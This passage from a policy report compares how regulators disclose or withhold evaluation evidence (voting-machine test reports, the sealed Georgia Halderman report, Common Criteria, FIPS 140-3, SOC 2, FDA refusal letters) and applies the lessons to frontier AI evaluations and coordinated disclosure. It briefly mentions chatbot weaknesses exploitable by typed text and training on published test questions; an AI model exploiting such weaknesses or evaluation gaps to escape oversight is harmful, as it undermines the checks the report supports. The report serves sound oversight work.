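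Besides the FAA, regulators in Europe and Canada carried out their own reviews of the aircraft before letting it return to service. But they too kept much of the technical evidence private, so the public had to trust several regulators instead of one.

### When a company sues to stop release

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, went to court in 2022 to keep safety information from being made public. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had received a public records request for Waymo's application to deploy its cars. The DMV let Waymo redact the application before releasing it. When the requester challenged the redactions, the DMV told Waymo it would disclose the full text unless the company obtained a court order.

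The redacted passages covered how the cars handled certain driving conditions, when they needed help from a human, and how Waymo responded to collisions. Waymo argued that these were trade secrets and that releasing them would help competitors and discourage companies from being open with the regulator. A judge in Sacramento granted an injunction the following month.

Some of this information could well have helped a rival build a driverless car. It also covered what passengers and pedestrians would most want to know. California had asked for it to decide whether the cars were safe enough for public roads. The DMV could reduce such disputes by asking companies to describe their safety performance and engineering in separate documents.

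### Access in Europe

Drug companies brought similar challenges in the European Union but lost. A 2001 regulation gives the public access to documents held by EU institutions. An institution must refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

PTC Therapeutics had submitted a clinical study report to the European Medicines Agency to get authorisation for Translarna, another drug for muscular dystrophy. When someone requested the report, the agency decided to release most of it, with details such as batch numbers redacted. PTC argued that the agency should have presumed the whole report to be confidential. MSD Animal Health made the same argument about toxicology reports on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs.

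The Court of Justice ruled against both companies in January 2020. It held that an EU institution may sometimes presume that a category of documents is confidential but does not have to, so the agency was entitled to examine each document individually. A company that objects must explain how releasing specific passages would harm its commercial interests, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. Neither company had shown this. The Court did not follow the advice of Advocate General Gerard Hogan, who had recommended a presumption of confidentiality for such reports.

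The FDA also gave Seife much of what Sarepta had submitted, so the two systems can produce fairly similar results for medicines. They differ more clearly in what a company must prove. Under *Argus Leader*, Boeing benefited greatly from having always kept its methods private. PTC had also kept its report private, but that was not enough without evidence that disclosing particular passages would cause harm.

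British law adds an explicit public interest test. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, a public authority can withhold trade secrets, or information whose disclosure would be likely to prejudice someone's commercial interests, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. An authority with documents like the FAA's would therefore have to consider the two crashes and the manufacturer's deception of its regulator, even after accepting that disclosure would help competitors. It could still withhold the documents. Companies may also invoke a separate exemption for information given in confidence, which does not have the same statutory balancing test.

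### Should courts or Congress narrow Exemption 4?

Law professor Deepa Varadarajan argues that *Argus Leader* gives too much weight to companies' habits of secrecy. If a company treats everything as private, it can meet much of the test without showing that secrecy serves any useful purpose. She wants courts to examine more strictly whether information is commercial and to adopt the Second Circuit's harm requirement. Congress could also restore the old test. A bipartisan group of senators proposed this in 2019, but their bill did not pass.

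The main objection to disclosure is that companies would submit less information. In *Argus Leader*, the Supreme Court said that one purpose of the exemption may be to reassure companies so that they cooperate with the government. INPO's officials defended the secrecy of their evaluations on similar grounds.

The objection is weaker when companies need a regulator's approval, as Boeing did for the 737 MAX and Waymo did for its cars. These companies might include less detail, but a regulator can reject an incomplete application. Drug companies still seek European approval even though the Court of Justice has refused to presume that their study reports are confidential. Courts could therefore apply a strict harm test to information that the law requires and give more protection to information that companies volunteer. *Critical Mass* drew this distinction, but courts would need to stop agencies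 from labelling a submission voluntary just to keep it secret.

Agencies can do a lot without waiting for courts or Congress. The FAA, for example, could tell manufacturers before they apply which safety findings and test results it intends to publish. FlyersRights lost its first argument because the FAA had made only vague promises, and the agency accepted that a clear warning would have changed the outcome. Advance notice would also weaken any claim for compensation, as it did in Monsanto's case.

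## Voting machine test reports, from secrecy to publication

The rules of the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), the federal agency that certifies voting systems, tell manufacturers which documents it will publish, including laboratories' test reports. Before the EAC took over, state election directors ran the testing programme and the public saw almost nothing of it.

### Testing under the state election directors

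The Federal Election Commission adopted the first national standards for computerised voting systems in January 1990. No national body existed to test machines against them, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual* (2006). The National Association of State Election Directors (NASED) later set up a programme run by volunteers. Manufacturers chose and paid private laboratories to test their systems, and a NASED committee reviewed the laboratories' reports.

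When a system passed, NASED listed it in a public spreadsheet with its tested components and a qualification number. *Sunlight on NASED ITA Reports* (Hall, 2009) says everything else was secret because manufacturers considered it proprietary. Researchers suspected the testing was poor, especially after the security expert Harri Hursti showed in 2005 that he could change a Diebold machine's results by tampering with its memory card. But they could not read the reports to find out whether the laboratory had missed the flaw or never looked for it.

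In 2009 the EAC released a large set of these reports in response to a freedom of information request. They covered software tests by a laboratory called CIBER on 15 products, mostly from Diebold and Hart. Hall, a researcher who had long criticised the secrecy, posted the reports online before analysing them. By then he was less critical of the testing programme. He thought many serious flaws had gone undetected, but he was not convinced that better testers or procedures alone would have prevented them, because the technology and the testing methods were also weak.

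The EAC's inspectors had already compared some of CIBER's reports with those of another laboratory, Wyle, which tested the same systems. They found that sometimes neither laboratory had run a test, because each expected the other to do it. CIBER's reports described so little of the work that "a reader or reviewer can not tell if all the testing was completed".

### The CIBER episode

These criticisms come from assessments of CIBER that the EAC kept confidential for about half a year. Richardson (2007) quotes them at length in *Federal Voting Machine 'Oversight' Committee Finally Releases 'Soiled Laundry'*, a post on a campaigning blog.

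The EAC was then deciding which laboratories to accredit for its new programme. An inspector assessed CIBER's laboratory in Huntsville, Alabama, in July 2006 and found that it did not follow its own quality procedures. It also had no standard test methods, and used either the manufacturer's tests or new ones written for each product. The EAC declined to accredit it that summer but did not tell the public. A national election followed in November. According to Richardson, CIBER had tested machines used by 68.5% of registered voters.

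The *New York Times* revealed the decision on January 4, 2007. New York's State Board of Elections then threatened to subpoena the EAC and CIBER. CIBER gave the board information about its failed application, and the EAC released the assessments on January 26. In its replies to the inspector, CIBER said that it was a small group whose staff often held meetings by calling each other down the hall, and that it had not known about some of the federal testing requirements when it wrote its procedures.

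Election officials were relying on CIBER's past work while the EAC kept the assessments secret, and six months was long enough to cover an election. The assessments gave officials a good reason to look again at systems that CIBER had passed, although they did not establish that any particular machine had miscounted votes. The secrecy did not protect any manufacturer's design, since the assessments were about the laboratory, but the EAC could reasonably have argued that a laboratory deserves time to correct its faults before officials damage its reputation.

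### California's Top-to-Bottom Review

California examined its voting machines again in 2007, when its secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned the University of California to review systems from Diebold, Hart and Sequoia. Separate teams read the source code, studied the documentation, tried to break into the machines and tested whether voters with disabilities could use them. The systems included Diebold's GEMS 1.18.24 and Hart's System 6.2.1, two of the products in the CIBER reports that Hall later posted.

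The teams found serious security flaws in all three manufacturers' systems. An attacker with access to one Diebold machine could create a virus that spread to the county's central computer and from there to other machines. The accessibility reviewers concluded that none of the systems met the legal requirements for voters with disabilities.

California's published reports described the flaws and what an attacker could achieve with them, while confidential annexes contained the details needed to carry out an attack. In August 2007, Bowen withdrew approval of the systems and then reapproved them with conditions. Polling places could generally use only one Diebold or Sequoia touchscreen machine each, mainly for voters with disabilities, and counties had to count those machines' paper records by hand.

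The manufacturers objected that the test was unrealistic because the reviewers had the source code and free access to the machines, whereas an attacker on election day would face locks, seals and poll workers. This is a fair criticism of any claim that an attack was likely, which the review could not estimate. But the attacker might be an election worker with keys to the building, and a determined attacker could spend much longer than the few weeks the reviewers had. Because the public reports explained what access the teams had, readers could weigh the objection for themselves.

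Other states could read the same reports but did not have to act on them. Halderman, a University of Michigan computer scientist who worked on the review, writes that Georgia kept using the same Diebold models statewide until the end of 2019 without patching them.

### How the EAC handles test reports now

The EAC's current rules are in two manuals, one covering the laboratories and the other covering certification. The commissioners approved a new version of the laboratory manual in March 2026. Manufacturers still choose and pay the laboratory, as they did under NASED, but they have less control over what happens after that.

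The Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026) prohibits laboratories from accepting fees that depend on the result. A manufacturer cannot change laboratories during testing unless the EAC agrees, which makes it harder to find a lenient one. If testing ends early, the laboratory must give the EAC its reasons and a list of failures, and the EAC announces on its website that testing has ended. A manufacturer therefore cannot withdraw silently, whereas the exit clause in METR's pilot allowed AI developers to do so.

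Under the Election Assistance Commission (EAC)'s *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual, Version 3.0*, the laboratory first tries to break into a voting system and reports any weaknesses to the manufacturer and the EAC. It then writes a test plan, which the EAC must approve. During testing, the laboratory reports every failure directly to the EAC, and the manufacturer has to investigate the cause. EAC staff review the final report and either approve it or send it back for more work. Before certification, the laboratory itself compiles the approved source code and deposits a copy with the EAC, so officials can later check whether a machine is running the certified software.

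The public can see some of these documents but not others.

| Document | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Test plan | The plan, without legally protected information |
| Report on attempts to break in | The manufacturer's statement that it has addressed all critical vulnerabilities |
| Test report | The report, without legally protected information |
| Step-by-step test procedures | Those that are not proprietary |
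| Source code | Nothing, if publication would reveal the actual programming |

The laboratory must write its report so that non-technical readers can understand it as far as possible, and must leave out trade secrets unless the report needs them. A laboratory or manufacturer that wants the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) to withhold a passage must identify it exactly, cite the law that protects it and, for confidential commercial information, provide evidence of competitive harm. The EAC disregards proprietary labels if the laboratory or manufacturer applies them to everything. If the EAC proposes to release a disputed passage, a laboratory has 15 days to object.

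Both manuals state that a product's features and performance are probably not trade secrets. They also define competitive harm as harm from a rival's use of the information, which excludes harm from upset customers. The 2026 manual still requires substantial competitive harm, so a manufacturer could challenge that requirement under *Argus Leader*. The EAC's best answer would be that it had told manufacturers in advance what it would publish.

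The rules also make another CIBER episode less likely, because the EAC now publishes its reviews of accredited laboratories and any decision to suspend or reject one. But it does not have to disclose faults it finds in a new laboratory's application while the laboratory is still correcting them.

### What a published report contains

A published test report contains much more information than NASED's spreadsheet did. It identifies the exact version of the system, summarises the result, and lists the failures that occurred during testing and how the manufacturer fixed them. The attached test plan shows what the laboratory set out to test.

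The final report always describes a system that passed, because the EAC returns reports of incomplete or unsuccessful testing. Drafts can show some of what happened earlier. In 2009 the EAC's *Test Reports* page listed the final report on Premier's Assure 1.2 system alongside drafts from February 2008 and July 2009, so readers could trace what had changed.

The report also omits any proprietary test procedures, which makes some tests hard for outsiders to repeat. The most important omission for security is the report on attempts to break in. There may be good reasons to keep its details private, but the manufacturer's statement does not include how many critical vulnerabilities the laboratory found or whether the laboratory agrees that they are fixed. The EAC could publish both facts without helping an attacker much.

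The value of a test report is also limited by the standard used in testing. Accredited laboratories had repeatedly tested Dominion's ImageCast X, and the EAC had certified it, before outside experts found serious flaws throughout the device. According to Halderman, the EAC held that none of these flaws violated the applicable standards.

### Georgia's sealed report

The ImageCast X is a touchscreen computer that prints a paper ballot. The ballot lists the voter's choices in text, but the counting machines read a square barcode that voters cannot check. Georgia chose the system in 2019, shortly before Judge Amy Totenberg ordered the state to replace its Diebold machines. In-person voters in Georgia must normally use the ImageCast X. In *Curling v. Raffensperger*, a group of voters and activists argued that the new system was also insecure.

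In September 2020, Totenberg let the plaintiffs' experts, Halderman and Drew Springall of Auburn University, test a device under a protective order. They spent about 12 person-weeks on it. Their most serious finding was a flaw in how the device loads the files that describe each ballot. An attacker who got into a county's central election computer could use the flaw to install malicious software on every ImageCast X in the county. The software could change the barcodes alone or both the barcodes and the text. The experts had no evidence that anyone had done this in an election.

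Totenberg sealed their report because she was concerned that someone could use it to attack an election, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Access to the findings then widened in stages over two years.

| Date | Event | Who gained access |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | The experts file the report | Lawyers and expert witnesses in the case |
| December 2021 | The court tells the parties to share it with the manufacturer | Dominion |
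| February 2022 | The court lets the experts send it to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA | CISA |
| June 2022 | CISA confirms the findings and publishes an advisory on nine flaws | The public, in outline |
| March 2023 | The EAC certifies Dominion's updated software | Nobody new |
| June 2023 | The court unseals the report | The public, apart from a few technical details |

Dominion had an update ready before the public could read the full report. A group of computer security experts argued in *Unsealing the Halderman report would be Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure* (2023) that keeping flaws secret after a manufacturer has patched them harms users. But Georgia had already announced that it would not install the update until after the 2024 presidential election. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, said that Halderman had found the flaws only because of his unusual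 access, and that normal security procedures would stop a real attack. His office pointed out that no jurisdiction had yet used the new software.

### Dominion's rebuttal and the end of the lawsuit

Dominion had hired MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to assess the experts' report. MITRE called the attacks "operationally infeasible" and concluded that most of them would change a statistically insignificant number of votes on one device at a time. According to Law360 (2022), the plaintiffs accused Dominion of breaking the court's order by giving MITRE an unredacted copy of the sealed report.

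MITRE assumed that officials strictly and effectively controlled access to the equipment. In early 2021, however, local officials in Coffee County, Georgia, had let outsiders copy the state's voting software. Halderman adds that Dominion did not give MITRE the equipment or software, so MITRE could not run any tests. These are strong reasons to give MITRE's conclusion less weight than the experts' findings about the device itself. MITRE was still right to ask how an attack would work in a real polling place. According to Votebeat, other readers of the sealed report, including Juan Gilbert, a computer scientist at the University of Florida, also thought Halderman had overstated the danger.

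The court released MITRE's assessment on the same day as the experts' report. Within two days, more than 25 security and election experts had signed a letter asking MITRE to retract its assessment. While both documents were sealed, most of the signatories could not have checked MITRE's assumptions against the original findings.

Totenberg held a 17-day trial in early 2024 and dismissed the case on March 31, 2025. She found that the plaintiffs had not proved that the system stopped them from voting or kept their votes from being counted, so they had no standing to sue. The Georgia Secretary of State (2025) called the dismissal a "resounding vindication of Georgia's elections". But Totenberg could not consider the merits of the claims because the plaintiffs lacked standing, according to WABE's *Judge in long-running lawsuit declines to block the use of Georgia's voting* (2025), and she wrote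 that she still had substantial concerns about the technology.

### Did publication cause harm?

Manufacturers once claimed that test reports were proprietary, and the laboratories claimed the same about test plans. The EAC has published both for well over a decade, and companies including Dominion and Election Systems & Software have continued to submit their products. There is no well-known case of a rival copying a design from one of these reports, probably in part because laboratories leave out design details. Manufacturers' continued participation is weaker evidence that publication does not harm them, because many states require federal testing or certification, and a company that stopped submitting products would lose those states as customers.

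Manufacturers lost business because of California's review, since counties could no longer rely mainly on some of their touchscreen machines. They lost it because customers learned about flaws, not because competitors learned how to build a better machine. Dominion has also suffered serious damage to its reputation, but its best-known legal claims concern false allegations that it rigged the 2020 election. Fox News settled one of these claims for $787.5 million in 2023.

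There is less evidence on harm to elections. CISA found no sign that anyone had exploited the Dominion flaws, but that was a year before the court released the full report. There is no well-documented case since then of an attacker using the report to change votes. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the kind of attack Halderman described could go unnoticed if nobody carefully audited the paper ballots.

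Publication could also make voters trust elections less. Halderman warned in his report that partisans would exploit the flaws to cast doubt on results, even if nobody attacked the machines. Secrecy could also reduce trust, because people who know a court has sealed a report may imagine something worse than it contains. The effect of either is very hard to measure in Georgia, where false claims about the 2020 election had damaged trust before the experts filed their report.

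The benefits depended heavily on what officials did next. California restricted its machines within days of the first public reports. In Georgia, confidential disclosure to Dominion and CISA was enough to produce an update, but the state did not install it before the 2024 election, even after full publication. Publication gave election officials in other states the details they needed to judge how urgent the problem was. Halderman said that parts of 16 other states used the ImageCast X and that CISA had not explained in its short advisory why its recommendations mattered.

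### Test reports and source code

None of these disclosures required manufacturers to publish their source code. The EAC keeps a copy of the code and publishes the test report, and California's reviewers read the code and published their conclusions about it. Manufacturers have a much stronger trade secret claim over code than over a list of failed tests.

Still, as with New York's DNA software, outsiders who can read the code may find flaws that testing missed. VotingWorks, a non-profit manufacturer, publishes the code for its voting machines and still sells them. Commercial manufacturers have more to lose by publishing their code, and attackers can search it for flaws too. But a manufacturer cannot count on its code staying secret. According to Halderman, unauthorised people widely distributed the software copied in Coffee County.

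## Public certificates with confidential technical reports

The EAC publishes the laboratory's own report on a voting system. For most other certified security products, buyers can read a certificate and a short public document, but the laboratory's full report goes only to the manufacturer and the authority that issues the certificate. This arrangement applies to thousands of products certified under Common Criteria, which covers security products in general, and FIPS 140-3, which covers encryption.

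### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. Each evaluation produces three main documents:

- The Security Target. The manufacturer describes the product, the threats it should resist, the security functions it has, and how thoroughly the laboratory should check them. This document is public, though the manufacturer may publish a shortened version without proprietary details.
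- The evaluation technical report. The laboratory records how it tested each claim, how it tried to break in and what it found. This report is confidential.
- The certification report. A national certification body reads the laboratory's report, can demand more work, and then publishes its own summary and verdict.

Manufacturers can write their own claims or adopt a protection profile, a shared set of requirements for one type of product. In either case, buyers need to read the assumptions behind the evaluation. Microsoft's Windows 2000, for example, passed at the fourth of seven assurance levels in 2002, but against a profile based on the assumption that its users were not hostile. The levels indicate how carefully a laboratory checked the claims, so a manufacturer can reach a high level even if its claims are modest.

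Governments that belong to the scheme's recognition arrangement accept one another's certificates without repeating the evaluation. However, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, the arrangement fully covers only levels 1 and 2, or up to level 4 if the product meets a jointly developed profile. Other certificates at level 3 or above count abroad as level 2.

### What a buyer of a Huawei product can check

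In July 2023 Spain's certification body, the National Cryptologic Centre (CCN), issued a report on DOPRA SSP, a software platform made by Huawei. The 13-page *Certification Report* (2023) is public and gives the exact version that the laboratory evaluated, V300R005C00SPC123B200, so buyers can check whether they are running the same version, which they may not be if they have since installed an update.

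The report also names the laboratory, DEKRA, and gives the main dates. Huawei applied in July 2019, and CCN received DEKRA's evaluation technical report in March 2023. Buyers can therefore see that certification took almost four years. They can also use the Security Target to compare Huawei's claims with their own needs.

CCN's report cites DEKRA's only by a reference number. A buyer would need DEKRA's confidential report to learn exactly which attacks DEKRA tried, how long it spent on them, or whether Huawei had to fix anything along the way. Without it, the buyer has to trust that CCN read the report critically.

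That trust is sometimes misplaced. In 2024 the French security company NinjaLab showed how to extract secret keys from Infineon chips found in products such as YubiKeys, small devices used to log in to accounts. The attack requires physical access to the device and specialised equipment. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. Because the laboratories' reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluators tried this kind of attack on the faulty function and missed the flaw, or never tried it. Researchers had the same problem with Diebold's voting machines. Publishing the full reports might have helped someone find the flaw sooner, but that person could have been an attacker.

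### FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. Federal agencies generally have to use validated modules to protect sensitive information. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes the requirements, guidance on interpreting them, and the handbook for accrediting laboratories.

The vendor hires an accredited laboratory to test the module. The laboratory sends its report to a validation programme that NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The programme's staff review the report and can send the laboratory questions. If they are satisfied, they issue a certificate and add the module to a public list. The test report, which contains the evidence for each requirement, stays confidential.

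The public gets the vendor's security policy, which describes the module's boundary, its encryption methods, its self-tests and the rules for using it securely. NIST specifies what each policy must contain, so a buyer can compare two modules quite easily.

The module's boundary can be the most important detail in the document. In 2010 researchers at the German company SySS found that they could unlock encrypted USB sticks from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim without the password, even though the sticks were certified under an earlier version of the standard. NIST initially attributed the fault to password-checking software on the user's computer, outside the certified module. The certificates were accurate, but many customers must have assumed that they covered the whole product.

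The programme's public list also records modules that lose their validation, marking each certificate as active, historical or revoked. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) includes a procedure for handling flaws found after validation. Failures before validation are much harder to see. NIST lists modules that are still being tested or reviewed, but vendors can choose not to appear, and a module that drops off the list may have failed or been abandoned.

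### SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports

Companies that store other people's data, such as cloud providers, often commission a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report from an accounting firm. In a SOC 2 examination, the accountants assess the company's security controls and, if the company chooses, its controls over other matters such as privacy. Their report describes the system, each control test and its result. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains that only specified parties with enough knowledge of the system may use the report. A customer usually signs a confidentiality agreement to get a copy.

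A SOC 3 report applies the same criteria but is written for the public. It gives the accountants' opinion and a brief description of the system, without the individual tests and results. If accountants checked 25 former employees' accounts and found that the company had closed three of them late, the SOC 2 report would list this exception. If they still concluded that the controls worked well overall, the SOC 3 report would give their favourable opinion without mentioning the late closures.

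This arrangement has an advantage over Common Criteria because customers who rely on a SOC 2 report can read the evidence. Its weakness is that no authority reads every report before the company can use it. Instead, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) relies on other accountants to review a sample of each firm's work. According to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), firms in its programme must undergo this review every three years.

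Accountants have warned that this may not be enough. Software vendors now promise SOC 2 reports within weeks or hours and refer clients to accounting firms that sign large numbers of them. Terry O'Brien, an auditor quoted by the Journal of Accountancy, said any five reports from such a firm can be identical apart from the client's logo. A customer with a single confidential report would struggle to notice this because it has no other reports to compare.

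In May 2026 the AICPA told peer reviewers that checking one SOC 2 file is often insufficient. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers who see warning signs such as implausibly short timelines will typically select about five engagements and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures.

In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to be a former customer accused the compliance company Delve of providing fake security certificates. Delve denied this, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. It said the posts came from an attacker who had stolen internal data, and that they mixed fabricated claims with material taken out of context. The company apologised for growing too fast, changed its network of auditors and offered customers free re-audits.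 The start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve.

These are still allegations, and Delve's offer of new audits does not prove them. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, cautions that nobody can tell how widespread such practices are. It suggests that customers be curious when dozens of companies all report zero incidents. But few customers see that many reports, so an accrediting body has good reason to collect and compare them.

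### Medicines and medical devices in Europe

Medicine regulators once kept most of the evidence behind their decisions private too. In October 2016, the European Medicines Agency began routinely publishing the clinical reports that companies submit for approval, which describe the companies' trial methods and results, often over thousands of pages. The policy also covers applications that the agency rejects or the company withdraws. The EU's Court of Justice later upheld the agency's release of such reports on request.

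Companies propose redactions and must explain how disclosing the text behind each commercial one would undermine their legitimate economic interests. They also remove or disguise details that could identify patients. In the first year, the agency published reports on 50 medicines, totaling about 1.3 million pages, and commercial redactions appeared on only about 0.01% of the pages. The agency makes readers agree not to use the reports to seek approval for their own products, to discourage rivals from exploiting the data.

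Publication on this scale takes a lot of staff time. The agency suspended it in late 2018, during its move from London to Amsterdam after Brexit, but made an exception for COVID-19 medicines. It resumed publication in 2023, starting with new active substances. There is no good measurement of how the policy affected applicants, but companies kept applying for approval while it was in force.

Medical devices remain closer to a split report, with a public summary and a confidential technical file. A 2017 EU regulation requires the manufacturer of an implant or other device in the highest risk class to write a public summary of its safety and clinical performance. The summary must cover the clinical evidence, the remaining risks and the alternative treatments and, where relevant, be written in language that patients can understand. A notified body, usually a private organisation that a government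 has authorised to assess devices, checks the summary against the technical file. Notified bodies must also record in a database the certificates they refuse, suspend or withdraw, and this information is public.

### The FDA's refusal letters

When the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug, it publishes much of its scientific review. For decades it did not routinely publish the complete response letters it sends when it refuses to approve one, so investors and patients learned about a refusal mainly from the company.

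A 2015 internal analysis cited in the FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) found that when companies announced that the agency had refused them approval, they did not mention 85% of its safety and efficacy concerns. This is strong evidence against letting a company summarise its own confidential evaluation, even when investors could sue it for misleading them.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of the letters. It released another 89 that September and promised to publish new ones promptly. The archive later grew to nearly 350, according to BioSpace's *Published FDA rejections point to manufacturing, data gaps as key stumbling blocks*. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies used it to find that more than half of refusals involved manufacturing problems. Other drug companies can learn from these mistakes, which a list of approved products would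 not reveal.

Companies also seem to have become more open. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* reports that Disc Medicine published its own refusal letter when it announced the decision in February 2026. Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, thought companies were giving more detail, but had not seen anyone measure the effect. Her impression is plausible, since the FDA's letter would quickly expose a misleading announcement. Repeating the 2015 analysis with recent refusals would be a much better test.

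The FDA redacts its rejection letters before publishing them, but companies complain that it fails to remove some sensitive information. In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the agency on behalf of an unnamed drug company, and the FDA paused publication. The petition claimed that a letter to Immedica Pharma had given competitors a "roadmap" to approval, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*. Capricor said that the FDA had published its letter without warning and misinterpreted its data (Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*). The FDA could address most of these complaints by giving each company a short period to propose redactions and publishing the company's reply next to the letter.

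The legal objection is more serious. FDA regulations treat the existence of an application as confidential if the company has not disclosed it. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, said that publishing certain letters is "just not legal". The agency has proposed a rule to remove this presumption of confidentiality, and its former commissioner Marty Makary asked Congress for explicit authority to publish.

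An agency can easily interrupt a publication policy that depends on its discretion. The FDA posted 14 more rejection letters on July 10 after a three-month pause (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause*). In October it promised to maximise disclosure, but by November 12 the releases appeared to have stopped again (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

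### Four conditions for an informative split report

A reader can learn a lot from a short public document if four conditions hold:

- There is a public standard, so readers know what a product had to do to pass.
- Evaluations have comparable scope, so that two certificates for similar products mean roughly the same thing.
- An accrediting body reads the full report and can reject it or penalise the evaluator.
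- There is a public record of failures and withdrawals, so that readers can interpret a missing certificate.

| | Public standard | Comparable scope | Accrediting body reads the full report | Public record of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Yes | Mainly for products that share a profile | Yes | Partial, since failed evaluations usually stay private |
| FIPS 140-3 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partial, for the same reason |
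| SOC 2 and SOC 3 | Yes, but companies design their own controls | Varies | Only a sample | No |
| EU medicines | Yes | Mostly | Yes, the regulator assesses the evidence itself | Yes |
| Frontier models | No agreed standard | Rarely | No | No |

These conditions make it harder for a company to get a misleading certificate and easier for a reader to notice one, but they do not guarantee that a product is safe. The Infineon chips were certified under a scheme that meets the first and third conditions well.

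The third condition is probably the most important for a short certificate, because the public cannot check the evidence and another body must do it. This check only helps if that body is competent and willing to reject bad work. NASED's committee also reviewed laboratories' reports on voting machines, but it still accepted poor ones from CIBER.

### How frontier model evaluations compare

No public standard specifies what a frontier model must do to pass a safety evaluation. Brundage and colleagues describe even the standards for how companies should work with outside evaluators as nascent. Developers set many of their own risk thresholds, so staying below a threshold can mean different things at different companies. Agreeing on a standard for passing will be hard because the models and tests change quickly. A standard for the evaluation process would be easier to write, and could specify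 the minimum access and testing time and the limits that an evaluator must disclose.

Comparable scope is easier to achieve. In its pilot, METR asked the same question about four companies, which made the scope more comparable than in four unrelated evaluations, although METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. An evaluation of a single model can also miss risks elsewhere in a company, much as the certificates for the USB sticks did not cover the password software. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover a company's internal use of AI, information security and decision-making as well as its public products.

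The scope of an AI evaluation must also include a date and a version. Huawei's customers can check a version number, but an AI company may change a model's instructions, safeguards or surrounding software without changing its name. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings include the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. This would be stricter than the rule for most security certificates, which remain valid for a fixed number of years.

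No accrediting body reads the private reports that evaluators such as METR write for AI developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, with the power to revoke an evaluator's accreditation. It would need access to confidential reports, and evaluators cannot grant that access if their contracts forbid it. Peer review might be a quicker way to start. A few evaluators could read a sample of one another's full reports, as accountants do, if developers agreed to this in their contracts. But the field is small, and evaluators who often work together may be reluctant to criticise each other.

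Of the four conditions, frontier AI falls furthest short on the public record of failures. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals whether negative findings "were softened or withheld". Laws in some places now require developers to publish summaries, but no register lists all the evaluations that outsiders began, finished or abandoned. This condition would be the easiest to meet, because a register needs only names, dates and purposes.

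Until these conditions are in place, the public part of a frontier evaluation needs to contain more evidence than a security certificate. CCN can publish 13 pages about a Huawei product because its staff can check the verdict against DEKRA's report. When METR publishes a conclusion about an AI company, no equivalent body has read the private report on the public's behalf, so readers need to see much more of the reasoning.

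## Withholding security flaws, hazardous knowledge and test questions

Evaluators who want to publish as much evidence as possible about a frontier model still have to withhold some of it. Attackers could use a description of an unfixed flaw, someone planning a biological attack could learn from a model's answers, and developers could train their models on published test questions. These risks would remain even if AI companies gave up every trade secret claim.

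### Private notice, a deadline and publication

Security researchers usually deal with unfixed software flaws through coordinated disclosure. They tell the vendor privately, give it time to repair the flaw, and then publish. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, explains its timetable in a policy it last updated in July 2025:

1. The team sends the vendor a detailed technical description. The vendor has 90 days to release a fix.
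2. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix.
3. A vendor that needs slightly longer can get up to 14 extra days, but only if it commits to releasing a fix within them.
4. If the vendor does nothing, the team publishes the details on day 90. If the vendor refuses to fix the flaw, the team publishes them along with its own assessment of the vendor's response.

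If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the vendor has seven days.

For over a decade, Google's researchers had let vendors choose when to publish. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Of the 2,131 flaws that later came under the 90-day deadline, vendors fixed 95.5% in time, counting the extra days. Project Zero compiled these figures itself. It acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over other people's, so deadlines may speed up repairs in general by less than its record suggests.

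The main objection is that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Project Zero replies that its reports usually describe only one part of a working attack, and that anyone able to build the rest could probably find another flaw. That argument is plausible for the complex software Project Zero studies, but much less so for a chatbot weakness that anyone can exploit by typing a paragraph.

In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it announces each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, says the notice names the vendor, the product and the deadline but gives no technical details. Willis mainly wanted to alert companies that build the vendor's software into their own products, because users stay exposed until a fix reaches their devices. Georgia's voters were similarly exposed when the state put off installing Dominion's update.

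AI evaluators could copy this arrangement by announcing at once that they have found a flaw and describing it later. But Project Zero can enforce its deadlines because it doesn't need a vendor's permission to publish. An evaluator with confidential access would have to write the deadline into its contract.

### Weaknesses that outlast the deadline

Developers can often repair the ordinary software around an AI model quickly. US government testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

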